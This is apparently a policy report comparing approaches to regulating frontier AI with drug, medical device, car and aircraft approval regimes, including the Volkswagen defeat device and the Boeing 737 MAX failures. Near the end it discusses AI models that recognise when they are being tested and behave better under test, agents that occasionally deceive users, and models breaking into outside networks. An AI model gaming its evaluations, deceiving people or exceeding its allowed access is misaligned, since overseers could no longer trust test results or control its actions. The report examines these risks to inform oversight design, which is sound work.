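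The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the data reveal little about the Act's effects because its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months covered, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Delays became less common over time, and the study found no publicly released model that developers delayed or withheld from Europe in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier, as when the export ban also cut off European customers' access to Fable 5.

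### The main objections

Critics of the Act worry that its burden will keep useful models out of Europe. John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider delays when they design and apply AI rules. But the heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on a small number of large companies that already test their models and publish system cards. Reporting those tests to the AI Office probably adds a modest cost. The cost could be much higher if the AI Office demands more testing or repairs, and nobody will know how often it does so until it has supervised several major launches.

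Others object that the EU has postponed the part of the Act that requires checks before sale. Software that ranks job applicants can stay on the market until December 2027 without a conformity assessment under the Act, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. The delay has a practical justification, since companies can hardly show that they meet unfinished standards. It also leaves the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact, but those powers are a poor substitute for the postponed checks, because a test for large-scale harm from a model is unlikely to reveal that one recruitment product treats older applicants unfairly.

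The most serious objection to the Act is that it relies on developers to test their own models and judge the results. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, Virkkunen warned that competition could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. She said that the Commission had sent them guidance on outside evaluation.

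The AI Office also plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July. Evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

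That would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly or incompetent tester. But even a well-qualified evaluator may hesitate to insist on more time if the developer still pays it and decides how long it has with the model. The AI Office could reduce this problem by setting minimum testing periods or choosing the evaluators. It can also evaluate models itself, though probably only a few at a time with its present staff.

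## Drug and medical device approval in the United States

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved the drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the FDA the most frequently cited model for stronger AI regulation, and a senior White House official cited it in May 2026. The FDA regulates drugs, dietary supplements and medical devices in very different ways, so its record shows the effects of both requiring approval and not requiring it.

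### From policing to approval

A 1906 law let federal officials act against bad drugs already on sale, but it did not require makers to test new ones for safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the solvent, a chemical relative of antifreeze, was poisonous. According to the FDA, the product killed 107 people, many of them children.

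The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the name "elixir" wrongly implied that the drug contained alcohol. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) says that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but still had not acted. After the deaths, they passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the FDA, which had mainly confiscated adulterated drugs, increasingly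 evaluated new ones.

Under the 1938 Act, a company could still start selling a drug by default if the FDA did not object within 60 days. (The framework that lets a developer release a model when CAISI misses its deadline has the same default.) In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept sending the application back for more evidence, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still holding it up when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

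The United States had 17 known cases of birth defects caused by thalidomide, partly because the company had already given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in trials. Companies needed the FDA's permission to sell a drug at the time, but not to test it on people.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required makers to prove in clinical trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA got 180 days to decide on an application, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not acted. Companies also needed the FDA's permission to test drugs on people.

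### How a drug reaches the market

A company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials, which it may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients, and the largest enroll thousands.

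The company and FDA staff agree in advance on the end points, the outcomes that will count as success. Survival is the obvious end point for a cancer drug, but it can take years to measure, so the FDA often accepts a substitute that should predict survival, such as a shrinking tumour. The company then submits its full results, and a team of FDA experts usually takes 6 to 10 months to decide. The experts weigh risks against benefits, so they may approve a fairly toxic drug for a deadly disease but refuse a less toxic one for headaches.

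*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. This leads companies to run more tests, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would need to launch. Drug companies make most of their money from new products, so even a company with several successful drugs must soon return to the FDA with another, and a reputation for poor evidence could slow that application. Frontier AI developers release models much more often than drug companies release drugs, so they would have at least as much reason to keep a regulator's trust.

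The AI Now Institute argues that the knowledge produced by the approval process is as valuable as the refusals. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who says that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Being barred from selling a product is also a stronger deterrent for a large technology company than a fine, which it can treat as a cost of doing business.

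The FDA has less influence over a company once its drug is on sale, because finishing a study late no longer delays sales. The agency can still order further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug, and it collects reports of harm from doctors and companies. But for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies (31%) five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An AI law that let developers release a model first and finish the safety work later could have the same problem.

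### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known criticism of drug approval is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He used the pattern of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have reached the market without the 1962 amendments, and found that the actual number was less than half his prediction. To estimate the benefit, he looked at sales. If doctors had often wasted money on useless drugs before 1962, they should have abandoned many of them with experience, but he saw little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments had cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

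Critics doubted that sales could show whether a drug worked. Patients often recover without treatment, and a doctor who sees a few dozen cases can't easily tell a useless drug from a modestly effective one. The FDA's review of drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 supports the critics. By 1984, the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective.

The amendments were also not the only cause of the decline in new drugs. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where a committee reviewed new drugs for safety under a voluntary agreement with the industry. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation probably explains much of the difference, but something else, perhaps a shortage of easy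 discoveries, was slowing research in both countries.

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even under extreme assumptions, they estimated that drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of about 56,000. The same year, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. Both findings can be true, because extra staff can make reviews faster without making them worse, while a deadline may push officials into approving a drug they still have doubts about.

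FDA officials are also more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, and Congress holds hearings, whereas patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. Officials therefore have a personal reason to be too cautious. An AI authority would be under similar pressure, although the developers it delayed would protest far more than those patients do.

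### Supplements and the ephedra case

Under a 1994 law, companies can sell most dietary supplements without showing the FDA that they are safe or effective. To take one off the market, the agency has to show that the product presents a significant or unreasonable risk.

Ephedra, a plant stimulant sold for weight loss and athletic performance, shows how long it can take the FDA to remove a supplement from the market. After reports of heart attacks and strokes, the FDA proposed limits on the dose in 1997. It withdrew most of the proposal in 2000 because critics had attacked the evidence behind it. Metabolife, one of the largest sellers, had received thousands of complaints from customers, but the law did not require it to pass them on to the FDA, and it waited until 2002 to hand over more than 13,000 of them. In February 2003, Steve Bechler, a professional baseball pitcher who had been taking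 ephedra, died of heatstroke. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, but a manufacturer sued, and the ban was not secure until an appeals court upheld it in 2006.

Ephedra was sold as a supplement, so it could stay on the market as long as evidence of harm was lacking, and the company that knew most about the harm had every reason to stay quiet. If ephedra had been regulated as a drug, the company would have had to pay for trials and could not have sold it without sufficient evidence. American law treats general-purpose AI models much more like supplements than drugs. MedTech Dive reports that a chatbot offering mental health support does not currently fall under the FDA's authority if it is a general commercial product, even if people use it in place of a therapist.

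Ephedra is weak evidence about supplements in general because most are much less dangerous. Full drug trials for every vitamin pill would cost a great deal and prevent little harm. The ephedra case better supports requiring companies to report serious harm, as Congress did for supplements in 2006.

### Devices that resemble earlier devices

The FDA divides medical devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Most class III devices need pre-market approval. Many class II devices use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the 1938 Act. Their makers have to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate.

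Almost all medical AI has taken the 510(k) route. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) examined every entry on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. About three-quarters were in radiology, and the annual number grew from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. The review times below come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers devices up to 2024.

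| Route | What the maker must show | AI authorisations to June 2026 | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device on sale | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo | That a new kind of device has acceptable risks | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| Pre-market approval | Safety and effectiveness | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

The last review time rests on only four devices. The longer times also partly reflect the harder cases that take those routes.

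The 510(k) route is quick because the FDA does not ask the maker to prove everything again, but small differences can add up. Suppose an AI tool finds 95% of tumours, and the FDA accepts each successor that finds at most one percentage point fewer than the last. After ten generations, a tool that finds only 85% could be on sale, although no single comparison showed a large drop. Some devices are also compared with quite different ones. Alshahrani cites research that traced the predicates of many AI devices (the earlier devices they were compared with) back to devices with no AI, and another study that found most evaluations used past data from a single site.

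De Novo grants have a lasting effect because the first device in a category gets a closer review, and later makers then rely on that device when they seek clearance for their own. Of the 40 De Novo grants given to AI devices, 22 created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through 510(k).

An approval route based on similarity to earlier products would let an AI authority keep up with frequent releases, but it would be risky for frontier models. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview would have looked nearly equivalent on paper, but only the second could take over the Cooling Tower network.

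The FDA has a better method for software that changes often, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An AI law could use the same method for safety repairs and routine updates, and keep full review for newly trained models.

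### Generative AI devices

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by the autumn of 2026, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A conventional tool might classify a scan as "tumour" or "no tumour", so testers can check a representative sample of cases. A generative tool can produce almost any text in reply to almost any question. The FDA wrote in an August 2026 discussion paper that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

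The paper suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors, who pass examinations, practise under supervision and face periodic checks. Take a tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Under the approach described by the law firm WSGR, its maker would first run benchmarks for three kinds of competence:

- safety, such as whether the tool avoids dangerous advice
- clinical proficiency, such as whether it describes the X-ray correctly
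- generalizability, such as whether it does as well with other hospitals' patients and equipment

A tool that acted on its own, for instance by ordering further scans, would need more tests. The maker would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, perhaps by comparing radiologists who use the tool with those who do not. After launch, the maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changed, have independent clinicians check samples of the tool's reports, and watch for a decline in performance.

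The FDA would judge the finished device, including its instructions, safeguards and interface, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough. Since many device makers rent their models and know little about how those models work, the agency is considering voluntary files in which a developer such as OpenAI could confidentially describe its model.

This approach suits medical products because doctors can say what a good answer looks like. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a product could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because benchmarks of clinical skill would not test for that risk.

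The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the device closely afterwards. Its experience with late follow-up studies is a reason to doubt that the monitoring results would arrive on time. It would be safer for approval to expire automatically unless the maker delivered them, because the maker would then lose sales if the evidence was late, as it does before approval.

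None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers, and Covington expects that formal rules could take months or years. Meanwhile, many companies are building administrative tools that need no approval. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that nobody wants to be "the guinea pig". The FDA is running a pilot that lets some companies, including one that offers therapy through an AI voice agent, collect data from real use without first getting authorisation.

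### How well the drug model fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would work for frontier models under 2024 conditions, though they do not rule it out for the future. The first problem they raise is deciding what the regulator would approve. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so medical researchers can combine the experience of thousands of patients. But customers and other companies can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. Each change may alter the model's risks, so evidence about one version may be of little use in judging another.

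They also point out that a drug is usually harmless once its developer abandons it, but people can steal or misuse an AI model even if its developer never meant to sell it. An authority might therefore have to approve large training runs as well as releases.

A deeper problem is uncertainty about the harms of AI. Drug regulators know where to look for most harms from drugs, such as in the liver and the heart, and have decades of statistics on how often they occur. With AI, experts may be unable to assign a probability to a known danger, and there may be other dangers that no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare attacks on a model's safeguards with the stress tests that regulators used on financial institutions before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, so the institutions passed.

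AI testers have one advantage over drug researchers, because they can run a model thousands of times at modest cost and without endangering people, as long as containment holds. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks was larger than almost any drug trial. Carpenter and Ezell's complaint about the lack of large samples is therefore less convincing for behaviour that testers know how to provoke. But however many tasks testers simulate, the tasks may not resemble what attackers will try, whereas the patients in a good drug trial resemble the people who will later take the drug.

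The third difficulty is that the risks can spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the harm stops growing when they stop. An AI model, even one released abroad, could help one person start an epidemic among people who had never used AI. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to coordinate their rules far more closely for AI than for medicine. The risk of spread weakens the case for a purely national veto, but it weakens the case for relying on recall even more, because withdrawing a model would not stop an epidemic that had already begun.

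Some argue that governments could get closer to a workable system for AI by starting with lighter rules and learning from them. The FDA began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale. It gained the power to block new drugs before sale decades later, when pharmacology and statistics had improved. Officials could similarly learn what to measure in AI from incident reports, better evaluations and registration of large models. Strict rules also don't always give way to lax ones. Europe long had weaker drug standards than the United States, but it later tightened them, and the United States did not lower its own to match.

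The FDA learned gradually from disasters, which makes its approach risky to copy for AI. The sulfanilamide deaths led to a better law within a year, but society might not recover so easily from the worst AI failures. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this risk may justify stricter rules from the start.

The AI Now Institute, by contrast, finds FDA-style review best suited to AI applications with a definite use, such as software for hiring or diagnosis, where a regulator can assess both safety and effectiveness. For the general-purpose models underlying such applications, it recommends at least mandatory documentation and suggests looking to financial regulation. It does not say whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It warns that the FDA's dependence on industry fees gives companies influence over their regulator.

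Its division of labour would catch a biased hiring tool, which AISI's tests would not cover. It would do little to stop people from using a widely available model to break into networks, because attackers would not seek approval for that use. Only a check on the model itself, or on the developer's safeguards, would come early enough to prevent such attacks.

### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* tries to answer several of these objections with a series of approvals, modelled mainly on aircraft certification. The approvals would apply to any model whose planned training used more than a set amount of computation.

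1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will grow and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then authorises the training.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
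4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that states how the developer may deploy it and what monitoring must continue.

The first stage addresses theft and dangerous experiments. It could have let a regulator ask about OpenAI's containment before the company built the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Agreeing on the experiments in advance would also make it harder for a developer to choose flattering ones afterwards, just as setting end points in advance does in drug trials.

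The proposal describes several unsolved problems. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would show a model to be safe, or reliable experiments for all of them. A developer could secretly use an unapproved model inside the company. The computing threshold may also fail to screen out safe models, so the regulator could receive more applications than it can handle as methods improve and more developers pass the threshold. Better methods could also let a dangerous model stay below it. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, but by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a standard test of knowledge. To avoid examining the wrong models, a regulator would have to keep revising the threshold or supplement it with quick tests of ability.

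### The price of waiting

Opponents of licensing worry most about lost progress. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, say an "FDA for algorithms" and similar proposals would cause "technological stagnation" and threaten American leadership in computing. Delaying a general-purpose model would hold back programmers, scientists, teachers and the people who defend computer networks, whereas delaying a cancer drug harms patients with that cancer. Small developers might also be unable to afford the process, which would leave the market to the largest companies.

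The FDA's usual pace would be too slow for AI models. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest models' cyber abilities would grow by a factor of about 2.4 during a 6-month review (2^(6/4.7)) and 4.4 during a 10-month review (2^(10/4.7)). By the time the authority approved a model, its developer would probably have a much stronger one waiting, and foreign competitors might have released theirs.

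However, most of the time and money in drug development goes into trials, which have to wait for human bodies to respond, while an AI evaluation can take days or weeks. An authority with enough staff could probably decide in a month or two, at least when the evidence was clear. The FDA's experience since 1992 suggests that paying for more reviewers saves time. Users would also lose less from a short delay than patients do, because a programmer can keep using the previous model, while a person with an untreatable disease may have nothing else to try.

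Waiting for approval would hurt some users much more than others. A company defending a hospital's network may badly need the newest model if attackers will soon have something similar. The FDA can let seriously ill patients take a drug it has not yet approved. An AI authority could similarly let vetted defenders use a model during the review, provided it published its criteria for choosing them.

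## Safety checks on cars and aircraft

In the United States, a new type of airliner needs the government's safety approval before it can carry passengers, but a new type of car can go on sale without it. Europe requires approval for both. The history of these rules helps to distinguish the effects of testing from the effects of the power to refuse approval. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles because of a crash test run by an organization with no legal power over them. Volkswagen's diesel cars and the Boeing 737 MAX passed official checks that should have stopped them.

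### Cars that their makers certify

A 1966 law lets NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, set safety standards for vehicles, and makers certify that their own vehicles comply. Under *49 USC 30115*, a maker may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know the certificate is false. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms, according to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026). Without objective terms, a maker would not know what it was certifying and an inspector could not prove a violation.

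NHTSA has tested vehicles for compliance since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, points out that inspectors can take any new vehicle from any dealer's lot. The council has an interest in a system that lets its members sell cars without waiting for approval, but testing the cars that customers buy, instead of samples prepared by the maker, is a real advantage.

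The law also requires a maker that finds a safety defect to notify owners and provide a remedy, usually for free, even if no federal standard applies to the faulty part.

NHTSA also runs crash tests to inform buyers and publishes the results as star ratings. A car that meets every legal standard can be sold even if it scores badly.

### A crash test with no legal force

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, runs its own crash tests. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, as when a front corner strikes a tree or pole. The impact often misses the main rails of the frame, so other parts of the car must absorb most of the energy.

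When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced its small overlap front crash test, nearly every car was already earning a good rating in its older frontal test. Only about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating in the new test at first, and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Makers redesigned their cars, sometimes at significant cost, as The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts* describes. By 2023, virtually every vehicle tested earned a good rating.

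The institute then checked whether the ratings predicted deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, after the researchers adjusted for vehicle type and weight and driver age and sex. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports that the last figure was not statistically significant. Federal data do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include all frontal crashes. This probably hides a larger effect in the kind of crash the test imitates. But good-rated cars were probably newer designs on average, and other improvements may explain part of the difference.

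IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The estimate is how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. It attributes every improvement to the tests, including those that makers would have made anyway, and the institute was evaluating its own programme. But even if the tests caused only half of the reduction in deaths, they saved about 24,000 lives.

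Manufacturers mainly improve what safety tests measure. After the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a back-seat dummy to its older frontal crash test, the Hyundai Sonata got the lowest possible rating in 2023, even though it protected the driver well. Hyundai has since improved the rear seat, according to NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be*.

Several conditions probably helped publicity to work. Every car hits the same barrier at the same speed, so buyers can compare scores. Buyers also expect to ride in the car, so they have a personal reason to care about the result. Federal standards and recalls were already dealing with the worst products when the institute began its ratings in 1995. No study has isolated the effect of each condition. The institute's roof-strength test shows how publicity and law can reinforce each other. The institute dropped that test in 2022,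 after the federal government had adopted similar requirements for all carmakers.

The institute's funding helps too. Insurers pay less when fewer people get hurt, so they have reason to want a demanding test.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Under European type approval, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. The authority relies on tests of sample vehicles, and approval in one EU country is valid in all of them. In the United States, a maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a car's exhaust emissions before it can sell the car, but it needs no such approval for crash safety. Volkswagen's diesels obtained approval in both Europe and the United States.

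In a standard emissions test, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of this procedure, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car and how long the engine had been running. When it detected a test, it switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. These gases harm people's lungs. About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software, some from the 2009 model year.

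The fraud came to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road. Using portable equipment, they found that two Volkswagen models polluted far more than they had in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall, but California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. The EPA and California then made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after that, in September 2015.

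The approval system had therefore failed for about seven years, but the power to refuse approval helped end the deception. Once the researchers had shown that something was wrong, the regulators could stop Volkswagen from selling its next cars until it gave an honest answer.

Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, in addition to civil settlements. The EPA was still approving modifications to the cars in July 2018, almost three years after the company's admission, and had rejected one of its proposals.

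A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA said it would screen cars for software that cheats on emissions tests. The EU began to require on-road emissions tests for new types of car in September 2017. These tests make it much harder to cheat by recognising a laboratory, because ordinary traffic gives the software fewer signs that the car is being tested. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

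### How an aircraft gets approval

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in stages. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the regulations, and a production certificate confirms that the maker can build copies that match the design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. If the maker changes an approved design, it can apply for an amended type certificate, for which it mainly has to show that the changed parts and the areas they affect meet the regulations.

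The FAA delegates much of this work. The manufacturer's own employees check designs and aircraft on the agency's behalf, and FAA staff supervise them. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an aviation blog post defending the practice, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has tens of thousands of engineers who know the design in far more detail. To repeat all their work, the FAA would need an engineering staff comparable to Boeing's.

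Most aviation authorities delegate some safety checks, and the results have generally been very good. American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years when the Joint Authorities Technical Review published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed.

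### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth variation on that design, and the FAA granted it an amended type certificate in March 2017. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

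The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

On 29 October 2018, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

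The next table shows how little of what Boeing knew reached the right people at the FAA. It draws on the review, AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff.

| Known inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|
| Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development | FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
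| A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic"; federal guidelines assume 4 seconds | Boeing did not share the result, and no rule required it to |
| In 2016 an employee who acted for the FAA worried about bad sensor data and repeated activation | The employee raised the concerns only inside Boeing |
| The draft manual for pilots no longer described MCAS | The FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system |

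In 2013 Boeing planned to describe the MCAS software as part of an older system to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Boeing's concealment only partly explains the failure, because the FAA was also poorly equipped to ask the right questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that too few FAA specialists may have worked on the MAX and that some had little experience of its key technical features. Boeing had scattered the information on MCAS across many documents, and nobody evaluated the system as a whole. The review team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House Transportation Committee reported that FAA managers had overruled their own safety experts in Boeing's favor on some of its designs.

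Yet the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process mostly consisted of checking whether each part complied with rules whose writers had not anticipated software like MCAS.

### The grounding and the reforms

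After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond if the tail moved unexpectedly, but let the MAX keep flying. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was working on new software when a second MAX crashed. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

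The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing had to change the software, and the FAA decided to inspect each newly built MAX itself and to approve the airlines' training programmes. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during the grounding, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency also approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with them. The reforms are incomplete. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule that let Boeing certify the MAX as a variation on a 1967 design.

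The FAA was more demanding with the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft. It approved the plane in August 2026, after years of delay, and only once Boeing had updated the flight-control software, improved the cockpit alerts and redesigned a system that could overheat the engines, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

The FAA has also returned some of the delegated work to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency took alternate weeks to issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft. They found comparable production quality over eight months, so in July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's employees can carry out routine checks of finished aircraft, at least under close scrutiny. It provides little evidence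 about whether they would report a flaw in a new design when fixing it would delay the whole programme.

Direct government inspection also has limits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-air, and the FAA then capped production of the model, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). View from the Wing points out that Boeing had delivered the plane in October 2023, when the FAA was issuing the final certificates itself.

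### Where publicity could work for AI

Crash ratings are a good precedent for faults that hurt the customer, such as an agent's vulnerability to hijacking. Testers can give every agent the same attacks, so publishing the scores could lead developers to make their agents more secure, as the small-overlap test led carmakers to strengthen their cars.

The precedent is much weaker for dangerous abilities, because the victims are mostly strangers to the buyer. A high score on a hacking test may even attract customers who want a capable model for programming or security work, whereas carmakers do not advertise poor crash ratings.

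Publishing safety test results also has much less legal support for AI than for cars. The United States has no federal minimum safety standard for frontier models and no general recall law for them. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. A private institute could fill part of the gap, but it would need funders as well suited to the job as car insurers are. Insurers would have reason to pay for demanding AI tests only if they had to cover the damage that models cause, which depends largely on whom the courts hold liable.

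### Tests that a product can recognise

A predictable test is much riskier for software than for car bodies. Carmakers have known exactly how the small-overlap crash test works since 2012, but the test still improved their cars. A car body can't become stronger only when it is about to hit a test barrier, so makers had to build the strength in. Volkswagen's software, however, could change the car's behaviour whenever it detected a test, and a published procedure made detection easy.

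AI models are closer to Volkswagen's software, because some can detect when they are being tested. Changes in their behavior during tests may also be harder to uncover. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote instructions that investigators could eventually find in the code, but a model might learn to behave better under test without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet read its weights as reliably as ordinary code.

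The equivalent of an on-road test would be to observe models in ordinary use, for example by opening anonymous accounts, as GAO's investigators did, or by checking records of what agents did for real customers. This should catch frequent behaviour but would be less reliable for rare behaviour. An agent may deceive somebody only once in thousands of tasks, whereas a diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs.

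Volkswagen might have gone on blaming technical faults if regulators had not threatened to withhold certificates. The case therefore supports approval, although it is sometimes cited as an argument against it because the cars had passed. An AI authority could use a veto in the same way. If a model's record in use contradicted its test results, the authority could refuse to approve the developer's next model until the developer explained the difference.

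### Who does the approving

An AI authority would probably have to delegate too. Developers know their models better than any outsider, employ many of the people who can test them, and release new versions far more often than Boeing designs aircraft. The September accord between President Trump and the AI companies already relies on the companies' internal teams and on auditors they hire.

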